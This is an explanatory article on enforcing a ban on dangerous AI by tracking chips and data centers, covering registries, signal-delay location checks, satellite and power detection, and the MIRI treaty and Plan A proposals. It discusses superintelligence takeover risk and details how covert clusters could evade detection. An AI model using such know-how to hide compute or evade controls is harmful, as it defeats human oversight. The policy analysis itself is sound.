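# Enforcing a ban on dangerous AI by monitoring chips and data centers, and what it would ask of communities that refuse AI

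## The problem of abstaining communities and the case for monitoring hardware

Hardware monitoring is a proposed way to enforce a ban on dangerous artificial intelligence (AI). Authorities would track the specialized computer chips needed to build such AI, the data centers (large buildings full of networked computers) that hold them, and the electricity they draw. People who own none of this equipment would mostly not be monitored. Researchers use the word "compute" for both the computing power that trains and runs AI systems and the hardware that supplies it.

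These ideas were developed with governments and large companies in mind, but they also matter to much smaller groups that want nothing to do with advanced AI. Such a group is an abstaining community, and it may well use tractors, smartphones and hospital scanners. A low-technology community, such as a conservative Amish settlement, is an abstaining community that also owns few or no modern computers.

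The Amish as a whole do not fit that description. Futurism, citing New York Magazine, reports that Amish men in Holmes County, Ohio, have started using generative AI to write emails, draft contracts and make spreadsheets for their family businesses. In *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*, Ems describes people who adopt tools selectively, asking what each one would make them give up. Whether a settlement abstains from AI therefore depends on what its members own and use.

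### Why refusing AI does not protect a community

Refusing AI gives a community little protection from the worst harms that researchers fear, because those harms also reach people who don't use it. If someone used an AI model to help design a new pathogen, the epidemic would spread through markets, hospitals and church visits to people who have never used a computer.

Or suppose a company builds a system its engineers cannot control. This is the main worry of Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. For treaty purposes, they define artificial superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and they hold that anyone who builds it, anywhere, endangers everyone. How likely this is remains in dispute. They cite a 2023 survey of people at top AI conferences, in which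 38 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI comes to outperform people at every task.

If the harm spreads this way, a ban with gaps protects nobody for long. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. A joint US-Chinese pause without enforcement elsewhere might gain a couple of years. They draw a comparison with the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which has 191 parties but did not keep India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea from acquiring nuclear weapons. The world has so far survived those failures, but they think it could not count on surviving even one such failure with superintelligence.

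So an abstaining community has reason both to want a universal ban and to fear one. The bluntest way to enforce the ban is to watch everyone, an option the philosopher Nick Bostrom has taken seriously for sufficiently dangerous technologies. A household with no computer would then have to let in a camera or an inspector to prove that it still has none. This would bring the most change to the lives of people who did the least to create the danger. Scher and colleagues reject even the milder step of monitoring consumer computers. They doubt that governments could do it at all, and add that "it is certainly not morally desirable to do so."

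### Building new systems and misusing existing ones

"Dangerous AI" covers two dangers. Somebody may build a new system more dangerous than any that exists, or misuse a model already in circulation. The two require very different amounts of computation, and a measure that works against one may do nothing about the other.

An AI model is in practice a file of numbers, often many billions of them, which engineers call parameters or weights. Training is the computation that sets those numbers, and engineers call the whole computation that produces a model a training run. A market trader learns to judge pumpkins in a similar way, by guessing how heavy each one is, checking it on a scale and correcting herself, thousands of times over. Inference comes after training, when the model produces answers with its numbers fixed, much as the experienced trader can judge a pumpkin without the scale.

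The usual measure of a training run is its total FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as multiplying 3.7 by 2.1. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, according to Scher and colleagues. A person doing one operation every second without stopping would need roughly 95 million billion years.

Most people who use a chatbot never have a copy of the model. They send questions to the developer's data center, and the developer can refuse to answer or close their accounts. An open-weight model is a file that anyone can download, keep, run and alter without the developer's consent, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

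Building a frontier system, one of the most capable in the world, takes an enormous training run, but misusing an existing model may take only inference, which needs far less equipment. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had already passed their proposed ceiling for new training by mid-2025. Many of these models have public weights, and Scher and colleagues do not think it is feasible to stop people from using them. Their plan would instead forbid anyone to train such models much further.

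The dangers overlap in one case, because a finished model can do research that helps somebody build the next one. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not obviously do this well enough to matter, but such judgements quickly go out of date. They warn that once a model can cause a catastrophe through inference alone, authorities would have to control inference too, and the controls would be more invasive.

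### The argument for monitoring hardware

The case for monitoring hardware concerns the building of new systems. Set out in steps, with the fifth as the conclusion, it runs:

1. Building dangerous new AI systems takes large amounts of specialized hardware.
2. Authorities can detect and count that hardware, and few firms make it.
3. Legal duties can therefore attach to the hardware and to those who make or own it.
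4. A community without such hardware has no duties.
5. Authorities can therefore enforce the ban with almost no surveillance of that community.

Nearly everything hangs on the claim about quantity. "Compute is necessary" is the opening reason that the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives for checking on AI developers through their hardware. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, supply the history behind it. Over thirteen years the compute that went into training notable AI systems grew by a factor of 350 million, doubling about every six months. Developers kept paying because performance on the training task improves predictably as compute grows. Training an advanced system came to require tens of thousands of advanced AI chips, the specialized data-center processors of which Nvidia's H100 is the common yardstick. (An H100-equivalent is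 however much hardware matches the performance of one H100.)

That history does not prove that dangerous AI will always need as much computation as frontier systems have needed so far. Heim and colleagues themselves cite AlphaFold 2, a specialized model that predicted how proteins fold at a superhuman level after training on fewer than 10²³ operations, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 took. AlphaFold 2 is not a weapon, but a narrow model trained with similar computation could be dangerous, and a rule strict enough to catch it would also catch many harmless ones. Algorithms are also improving, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. How long the premise stays true depends on whether that decline continues and whether small, scattered groups of chips can do the work of one large cluster.

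The claim that authorities can find and count the hardware has firmer support. Heim and colleagues name four properties that make compute easier to govern than data, algorithms or finished models. It is detectable, because thousands of chips in one place draw a lot of power and are hard to buy or run unnoticed. It is excludable, because an authority can withhold or confiscate a chip, which can't be copied like a file. It is quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and engineers know how many operations a second each performs and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Finally, its supply is concentrated, so every builder of advanced AI depends on stages of production that few firms control, known as chokepoints. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and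 the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print their finest patterns.

Several of Heim's eighteen co-authors worked at OpenAI, and the post calls suspicion for that reason healthy. But this gives little reason to doubt its account of the supply chain, because Scher's team describes the same bottlenecks and would shut down the frontier work on which OpenAI depends. Both groups also see limits, since China has an emerging chip industry and cheaper, more efficient hardware is harder to spot.

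Counting chips is easier than finding them. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), think physical inspections could begin immediately. Inspectors would visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. But they need to know where the data centers are and be allowed inside. The hard case is undeclared compute, meaning chips or data centers that the owner has not reported. Records of chip smuggling and tests of what satellites and power meters can reveal are directly relevant to this problem.

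Heim and colleagues recommend rules that come close to covering hardware alone. They would exempt small-scale AI computing and all non-AI computing. Where companies rent out computing power, only direct buyers of very large amounts would have to identify themselves, which Heim and colleagues think would place almost no privacy burden on consumers. Lawmakers would do this with a compute threshold, a size of training run or chip cluster above which duties or bans begin. A threshold protects small owners only while it stays well above what they own. Heim and colleagues also warn that intrusive versions of compute governance could infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian regimes.

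Some duties would apply to people regardless of the threshold. Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as hardware, and their proposals include interviewing scientists who used to work on restricted topics and checking where they work now. An engineer who left such a job to join an abstaining community might still be contacted by the authorities about his past work, but his neighbors would not be contacted for that reason.

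Someone has to confirm that a community has no hardware, even though it seems true by definition that a community without hardware has no duties. A satellite image or a chip maker's sales records may be enough. If confirmation requires a visit, the community bears a burden despite owning no hardware. The detailed rules on reporting and inspection determine whether a visit is needed, and therefore how large an exception the word "almost" in the conclusion must allow for.

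Even a sound version of the argument does not address the misuse of released models. A person can run a downloaded model on modest equipment, without the large stock of chips that monitoring could detect. If such a person could start a pandemic, governments might turn to watching people after all, and the abstaining community would lose the privacy it had gained from hardware monitoring.

### Two detailed proposals

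Two teams have worked out in detail what controlling AI hardware would involve. Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, published their proposal in November 2025 as an annotated draft treaty. It is meant to halt progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades, while letting people keep using existing AI. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, each with a veto. The treaty would prohibit the largest training runs, require approval for medium-sized ones and leave small ones alone. Any cluster of chips above a modest size would have to be in a declared facility open to inspectors, who would also track new chips from the factories. If a state broke the rules, the coalition could respond with measures ranging from diplomacy and sanctions to disrupting the project by other means.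 The team concedes that the political will for this does not exist and that many of its numbers are best guesses.

The other proposal, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, appeared in July 2026. It is a year-by-year story of how governments might bring the world safely to superintelligence. The *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum lists its authors as Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo. They present it as a recommendation, not a forecast. In the story, decisive action by the US and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that delay would give society more time to prepare for superintelligence and solve the problems it brings.

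The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote a little of the plan's text but is not one of its authors, describes how it would work in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones and move them into data centers that each side may audit. The authors estimate that this would account for 98.5 percent of existing chips. New training pauses, then resumes under a ceiling on capabilities that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they hold the ceiling at about the level of the most gifted humans and use systems at that level to work out how to make stronger ones safe.

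Both teams want the chips kept in known places where inspectors can monitor them, but they disagree about what should happen next. The AI Futures Project is somewhat sympathetic to a full halt, which it calls Plan S. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, which quotes the scenario at length, the project expects that even a well-run halt would plausibly collapse within a decade or so into another dangerous race. It would rather use the years of calm to make AI progress under supervision. Scher and colleagues consider that supervised progress a gamble, since nobody yet knows how to make such systems reliably safe. The choice depends on how long a US-Chinese deal would last, and on whether more capable AI early in the deal would help with safety or add to the risk.

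The two plans also differ on whether to share algorithmic research. MIRI's team would restrict research into more efficient algorithms, because each advance means that inspectors must find smaller clusters. Under Plan A, the leading companies would publish their algorithms. The plan advises against releasing the weights of frontier models, however, because users can easily strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, and terrorists might then use it to design biological weapons. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic objected that free publication would probably lead to an algorithm that makes dangerous AI possible on modest hardware. A defender replied that the plan includes significant efforts to slow such progress, and that limiting what researchers may tell each other would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. If the critic is right,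 the first premise fails sooner under Plan A than under MIRI's treaty.

Neither team wrote its plan with abstaining communities in mind. The MIRI articles on training, chips, research and inspections place obligations on states, which would pass them on to companies and scientists. None of these articles mentions a group that refuses AI, and the closest they come is a concern to spare hobbyists and ordinary consumers. The AI Futures Project's stated aims likewise concern governments, AI companies and the public. What either plan would require of an Amish farm therefore has to be inferred from rules designed for data centers.

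The inference would differ between the two plans in at least one respect. MIRI's treaty would prevent superintelligence for as long as the treaty held, which is close to what an abstaining community would choose for the world. Plan A ends with superintelligence. In its scenario, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, governments would give AI the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons around 2040, once they were very certain that the systems were safe. A community that had kept every computer off its land would live under that arrangement too.

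## Tracking advanced chips from the factory to the owner

MIRI's draft treaty and Plan A both depend on governments knowing where the world's advanced AI chips are. No country runs a system that tracks them all the way from factory to owner, though US export rules and the records that chip companies keep for their own purposes provide parts of one. Firms that make, sell or operate the chips would do nearly all the paperwork.

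### One chip's route through the system

Suppose Nvidia designs a processor that a cloud company in Malaysia eventually buys. Nvidia sends the design to a fabrication plant, or fab, most likely one of TSMC's. Under Plan A, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, the US and Chinese governments would tell design firms and fabs to supply only licensed customers, and would send auditors to check that they comply. The auditors at Nvidia could read the order book to see how many chips of each model each customer has ordered.

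A fab prints many processors at once on a disc of silicon called a wafer. It records how many wafers it starts for each customer and how many working processors come out, and auditors could compare those numbers with Nvidia's orders. Auditors also have to investigate who the customers are, because a fab can count its chips correctly and still sell them to a banned buyer. Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through illicit procurement, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, and TSMC's count of those chips may have been accurate.

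A packaging plant then joins the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and seals them into one unit. This is a good point to open a registry entry, because the unit now has a serial number. Advanced chips can also use cryptography to prove their identity to a distant computer, a feature that Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* calls remote attestation. Auditors could check the plant's reports against memory deliveries. If suppliers delivered enough memory for 110,000 processors and the plant reported 100,000, auditors could investigate the difference. This memory is scarce, and the Russian-language ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* cites the research group Epoch AI for the view that the shortage is the main limit on Chinese AI chip production.

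Next, a company such as Dell or Super Micro builds the processors into servers, and its shipping records link each serial number to a machine and a destination. Crouse (2025), in *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips*, cites a Reuters report that US investigators have hidden location trackers in the packaging of selected shipments at this stage, and sometimes inside the servers themselves.

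When the Malaysian company takes delivery, the chip's owner and address are added to its registry entry. Someone then has to visit the address to check that the chip is there. Nvidia plans physical inspections after shipments reach its customers, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of processor Nvidia sells for AI.) A visit confirms that the chip reached the listed address, but the chip could still be moved within a month.

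Records tend to break down when a chip is resold, since the new owner may never have dealt with Nvidia. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, recommends making one body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, however often it changes owners. That body could be the chip designers, a trusted third party, or the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that enforces export controls. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an earlier paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), also recommends a central chip registry.

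A chip's registry entry should close only when the chip has been destroyed. An inspector would need evidence of the destruction, because working chips could disappear from the registry if owners only had to say they had scrapped them.

A settlement that has never bought an advanced AI chip has no registry entry to check, but that would change if the rules also covered gaming hardware.

### Finding the chips already sold

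A new registry would contain none of the chips already in use. To find those, an authority would compare the makers' sales records with what owners declare. Suppose the records show that a country bought 1 million chips. Owners there declare 970,000 and can prove that they scrapped another 15,000. The other 15,000, or 1.5 percent, might be running in a secret data center or lying in a landfill, or a clerk might have made a mistake.

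The count would start from sales records, which give the total number of chips sold and the last known buyer of each batch. IFP, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommended in 2026 that BIS maintain its visibility into sales of US chips. A law would then require owners above some size to declare the chips they hold. Known buyers who declared nothing would be obvious candidates for inspection. Inspectors would count the chips and read their serial numbers. Intelligence agencies would look for concealed chips through informants and intercepted messages, and would also search for undeclared buildings using other evidence.

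This approach matters for privacy because investigators begin with named buyers of very expensive hardware and widen the search only if chips are missing. How often they would need to widen it depends on how complete the records are.

### The 98.5 percent estimate

According to Astral Codex Ten's summary, Plan A's figure of 98.5 percent is based on the reasoning that most chips sit in data centers the size of small cities, which are hard to hide, and that investigators would find most of the others through customer records from Nvidia, TSMC and other firms. Rodriguez and Cox, who also summarize the plan, say that about 99 percent of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centers that owners could declare.

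The estimate assumes that both governments have opened their companies' records. Outsiders today know far less. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in April 2026, counted the chips that Chinese firms had bought legally, smuggled, made at home or rented abroad, and estimated the total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. A separate calculation, based on what China's AI models need, gave nearly the same number, but ChinaTalk claimed accuracy only to within a factor of ten. Later that year, the Institute for Progress put the figure at 4.6 million, according to ServerNews. With the total this uncertain, nobody can tell whether 1.5 percent of a country's chips are missing, so the 98.5 percent figure depends on the opened records.

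Plan A's supplement on covert projects estimates how much computing power a competent Chinese effort could acquire by diverting chips, starting a year before the deal, without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. Its estimate, with 80 percent confidence, is between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power. The scenario assumes about 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the start of 2029, so the range is 200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure equals ChinaTalk's estimate of all the AI computing power China could use in early 2026.

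A share of the world's chips is also different from a share of China's. According to Astral Codex Ten, the United States could be confident of at least 98.5 percent of China's chips. But *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a survey of the largest AI clusters, found that China had about 15 percent of the total performance. If that were its share of all AI chips, hiding 1.4 percent of the world's chips would mean hiding more than 9 percent of its own. The plan's researchers say they remain substantially uncertain about covert projects and that their intuitions differed, so 98.5 percent is best read as a rough central guess.

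Even if the 1.5 percent figure is accurate, it leaves many chips hidden. In a country with 10 million H100-equivalents, it would amount to 150,000, about as many as in a very large cluster in early 2025. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the hidden chips were in one place, well connected, and achieved 40 percent of that in practice, they would perform 6 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. They could repeat the whole training run of DeepSeek-V3, at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, in about 14 hours. In 100 days they could do more than 170 times as much computation.

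Plan A argues that the open projects would be far ahead of a covert one. One version of its scenario gives the covert project about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or one for every 400 in the world. Astral Codex Ten reports that, by Plan A's calculations, hidden chips would take more than a decade to produce an AI that could rapidly improve itself and give its owner a decisive advantage. Legitimate clusters are also growing. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projected that the leading cluster in 2030 would use two million chips and cost $200 billion in hardware.

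That is reassuring if the main fear is that a cheater will overtake everyone else. It is less reassuring to Scher and colleagues, who are concerned with what 150,000 chips can build in absolute terms. Better algorithms raise that amount every year, so a fixed hidden stock matters more the longer a ban lasts. A government that had lost track of so many chips would also be tempted to search beyond its list of buyers, though it would have little reason to start with a farm that lacks a large power supply.

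### Checking a chip's location by signal delay

Inspectors can't visit every data center every week. Several researchers therefore propose that chips answer periodic signals, or pings, that show roughly where they are. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes a network of landmark servers, computers at known sites around the world. A check would go like this:

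1. A landmark server sends the chip a message containing a new random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The signature shows which chip replied, and the new number shows that the reply is not an old recording.
3. The server measures the time between sending the message and receiving the answer.
4. The server converts that time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.
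5. Other landmarks repeat the check, and the chip must lie where all their circles overlap.

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If a signal's round trip to the chip takes *t* milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 × *t* / 2 kilometers away.

If the landmark is in Singapore and the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 kilometers of Singapore. Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometers away, is in that range. The whole Chinese mainland is outside it, as is Hainan, the island province in the far south of China, nearly 2,000 kilometers away. The registered buyer is in Malaysia, so the chip passes.

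If the reply takes 20 milliseconds, the circle grows to 3,000 kilometers and includes part of southern China. A slow reply doesn't prove the chip was smuggled, because network congestion can also cause the delay, but a fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby. Erich Grunewald, a researcher quoted in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, likewise says only that officials "can rule out that the chip is further away" than its intended buyer.

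Satellite navigation signals often fail to get through data center walls and are easy to fake. IAPS concludes that locating chips by signal delay is much less precise than GPS but harder to falsify, and still good enough to enforce export controls.

This check can't distinguish a chip that is switched off or disconnected from one that is broken, because none of them responds. When a chip does respond, the response doesn't show what it is computing, who owns it, or who is renting it that day. The check also gives only a rough location, which is a smaller problem for export controls than for a ban. Export officials need to know whether a chip is in China, but officials enforcing a ban need to know whether it is in a declared facility, and a circle 1,500 kilometers in radius could contain both that facility and a secret one.

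CSET compared methods by how verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable they are. It preferred a central ping system, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results, to inventory software, video inspections and having owners mail in chips for examination. Pings also become cheaper than inspections as the number of chips grows. IAPS had estimated that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET is more guarded, calling the cost feasible but "non-trivial." It expects the system to generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, but warns that the system's shortcomings have received too little attention.

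### Smuggled chips and the rules of 2026

CSET considers it indisputable that smuggled chips reach China and other unauthorized countries, but says the exact volume is unknown. ChinaTalk says its national estimate is so loose for two main reasons, one of which is that smuggling is hard to observe.

Criminal cases give some sense of the scale of smuggling. In late 2025, TRT World reported that US prosecutors had accused China-linked rings of trying to smuggle more than $160 million worth of Nvidia processors. In March 2026, the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Assuming a chip costs $30,000 and ignoring the cost of the rest of the server, $160 million buys about 5,000 chips and $2 billion buys about 67,000. One alleged conspiracy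 could account for nearly half of the 150,000 hidden chips in the example above. These are accusations, and they cover only the cases that investigators found.

Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, says buyers will take the risk because the profits are high, citing a markup of $2.8 million on chips.

US policy toward this trade changed several times during 2026. In January the government began to consider applications to sell China certain older but still powerful chips, including Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. According to ServerNews, the exporter has to show that the sale won't come at the expense of American customers, the Chinese buyer has to adopt procedures that support compliance with export controls, and the chips have to go through independent testing in the United States. An authority therefore learns who the customer is and sees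 the hardware before the sale is complete. By December Nvidia had stopped selling H200s under these licenses, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.

The Chip Security Act would go further and require checks after the sale. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent abroad. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the department could choose pings, inspections or another method. Rehman, a blogger with no legal background, also objects that the bill specifies "periodic" inspections instead of random ones. This objection is sound because an inspection proves less if the owner can predict it.

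On December 4, 2026, the act was close to becoming law. Eastland reported that Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval it needed, had agreed the day before to include it in the final version of the annual defense bill. Negotiators had made few changes. Congress still had to pass the defense bill, as it has every year for half a century.

Nvidia moved in the same direction before any law required it to. In late 2025 it was privately demonstrating optional software that estimates a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers, TRT World reported. In November 2026 the company made monitoring a condition of official partner status for cloud providers in Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. It also reportedly told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51 percent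 of their revenue outside China.

On November 30, Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* explains that the software combines server data with signal delay to judge whether chips are where they should be. The software covered more than 100,000 GPUs at the time, a small fraction of the millions in use. TechRadar notes that Nvidia had not said how it would punish a customer who refused.

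### Objections to location tracking

Critics doubt that tracking can work at the necessary scale. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that chips sit inside devices and servers, often in multilayered infrastructure, and that a chip's location means little without that context. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible."

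Recent evidence has weakened the industry's version of this objection. The Heritage Foundation notes that researchers have demonstrated delay-based checks on H100s. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an MIT Technology Review interview in which Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the act, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could track chips. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, but within weeks the company was requiring its customers to use such software. Tracking recent chips in cooperative data centers now looks feasible, but there is little evidence on whether it works against an owner determined to hide them.

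The point about context is stronger, because some Chinese firms legally rent Nvidia chips in other countries' data centers. A chip can therefore be at its declared location and still do work that the export rules aim to prevent. The Standard reports that the Commerce Department responded on November 17 by saying it would restrict shipments to Southeast Asian countries such as Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, and that a separate bill would let the department regulate remote access. A location check can't show who is using a chip, so the data center has to identify its customers.

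Another worry is that any feature that reports on a chip might give an intruder or a government a way in. China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors, which the company denies having. Supporters of the act reply that it rules out backdoors. Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, which would let someone disable a chip from afar. But the passage it quotes says only that nobody may read the act "as requiring" a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, so a company could still add one voluntarily. The delay check needs no such mechanism and can work without exposing the data on the chip. CSET would have a certified third party run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest.

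Another complaint is that honest companies would bear a burden because of others' misconduct, having to install the software, answer queries and admit inspectors while smugglers tried to avoid all three. The Heritage Foundation replies that firms could choose the method that suits them, and CSET recommends a trial period with that choice before BIS sets a standard. The expense looks modest compared with the price of the equipment. Rodriguez and Cox report that Plan A's verification hardware, which does more than locate chips, would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of a new data center.

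All these measures apply only to chips that American firms design. According to ServerNews, the Institute for Progress expects such chips to supply about 65 percent of China's AI computing power in 2027. Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act would not cover the other third, roughly. Registering Chinese-designed chips would require an agreement with Beijing. Beijing would be unlikely to let Nvidia or the Commerce Department run the landmark servers, so the two governments would first have to build a system they both trusted.

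## Finding data centers and large power draws

Chips that drop out of the sales records still need a building, cooling equipment and a steady supply of electricity to run, and an authority can look for those directly. After finding a data center, the authority still has to learn what the chips inside are computing.

### What a data center gives away

A large data center needs land, building permits and a grid connection, which may require new power lines and a substation. Local officials and the utility therefore know about it long before it opens. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* says permits and company publications are not reliable enough on their own and recommends satellite images as an independent check.

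In those images, the cooling equipment is the best clue. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, which has to be removed from the building. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, work out what sites of different sizes look like from above. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 megawatts (MW) of heat and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Yet the site fits in about 2,000 square meters, roughly the floor area of a supermarket. Only 3 percent of US commercial buildings below 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside such a small building looks odd.

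A site a tenth of that size doesn't look unusual. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel. A hundred H100-equivalents fit in a 12-meter shipping container, with outdoor cooling units like those behind many shops.

Utility records can also help identify a data center, because its electricity use stays high and nearly constant around the clock, while most commercial buildings use less power at night. Network traffic is less revealing, because during training the chips mostly exchange data with each other inside the building. An outsider would see only occasional downloads and uploads, which the operator can disguise or stop. Sensors can pick up vibration and noise from the cooling machinery, but only from close by, so they can help confirm a suspicion about one building but aren't practical for searching a whole country.

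Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, sort verification methods by how much cooperation they need. A government can use some of them alone, while others require access for inspectors or an agreement about hardware. It can use satellites without permission, but it needs access to the airspace to fly aircraft and a willing utility to get power records. A state that wanted to hide a large site could refuse access to both its airspace and its power records. It could also generate the site's power off the grid, which would leave no utility records.

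### How much power a cluster uses

Colossus, the data center that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee, gives a rough exchange rate between chips and electricity. In early 2025 it had 200,000 AI chips and needed about 300 MW, as much as 250,000 households, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. Since 300 MW is 300,000 kilowatts (kW), the sum is:

300,000 kW / 200,000 chips = 1.5 kW per chip

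An H100 by itself draws about 0.7 kW. The rest of the power goes to other server parts, the network and cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten use a lower figure of about 1 kW per H100-equivalent.

At 1.5 kW each, 16 chips draw 24 kW. The comparison with households implies an average of 1.2 kW per home, so 16 chips use as much power as 20 homes. A cluster of 100,000 chips draws 150 MW, as much as 125,000 homes. The table combines these per-chip and per-home rates with the cooling equipment that Koopmanschap and Barten describe. Their analysis goes no lower than 100 chips, and the first row extends it to a smaller number.

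| Chips | Power draw | Cooling equipment outside | Places with a similar load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16–24 kW | Ordinary air conditioning | Small shops with refrigeration |
| 100 | 100–150 kW | Ordinary commercial air conditioning | Mid-size businesses that run all night |
| 1,000 | 1–1.5 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, cold stores |
| 10,000 | 10–15 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | Paper mills, chemical plants, cryptocurrency mines |
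| 100,000 | 100–150 MW | The same, on a much larger scale | Smelters, the largest cryptocurrency mines |

Power data can therefore reveal a large site but not a small cluster. Even a 10 MW load doesn't by itself show that a site is an AI data center. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centers of that size worldwide, most presumably doing ordinary work. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States, some drawing up to 500 MW.

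Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 MW. This figure relies on a single test, in which researcher Joshua Clymer's automated classifier found every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below. Four is a very small number, and intelligence agencies may do better with better images, but the test involved no deliberate concealment. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if a government hid its work, nobody could rule out a secret site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the larger one would be difficult to hide.

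The relationship between power and computing also changes over time, because newer chips do more operations per unit of electricity. A cluster that can do a given amount of training will therefore draw less power each year. An authority that searched only for loads above 10 MW would gradually start to miss clusters as capable as those it once found.

### From a suspicious building to an inspection

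If analysts noticed cooling towers beside a warehouse that is not on the register of declared data centers, they would first check permits and company records for an innocent explanation. They would then ask the utility how much power the building uses and whether the load falls at night. Visual and electrical evidence are independent, so a building that passes one test may fail the other. If the warehouse still looked suspicious, the authority could ask the owner to explain.

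The last step is a challenge inspection, a visit to a site that the state has not declared. Scher and colleagues include such inspections in their treaty, along with power monitoring, whistleblowers and state intelligence. Once inside, an inspector can quickly tell a server hall from a refrigerated warehouse.

The number of innocent owners who would have to admit inspectors depends mostly on the size of cluster the authority is looking for. Suppose a country has a million businesses with steady loads of around 100 kW, and ten of them hide a cluster. A screening method that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest produces about 10,000 false alarms. If the authority looks only at loads above 10 MW, there may be 1,000 candidates, and the same error rate produces about ten false alarms, few enough for inspectors to visit every site in a month.

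### Why chips are easier to follow than buildings

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart would monitor both chips and data centers but rely mainly on chips. Among their reasons are that hidden sites are hard to find and that chips are closer to the activity the rules aim to control, since a large building may contain no AI hardware. The chip supply chain is also narrow, while thousands of firms can put up a building with good air conditioning.

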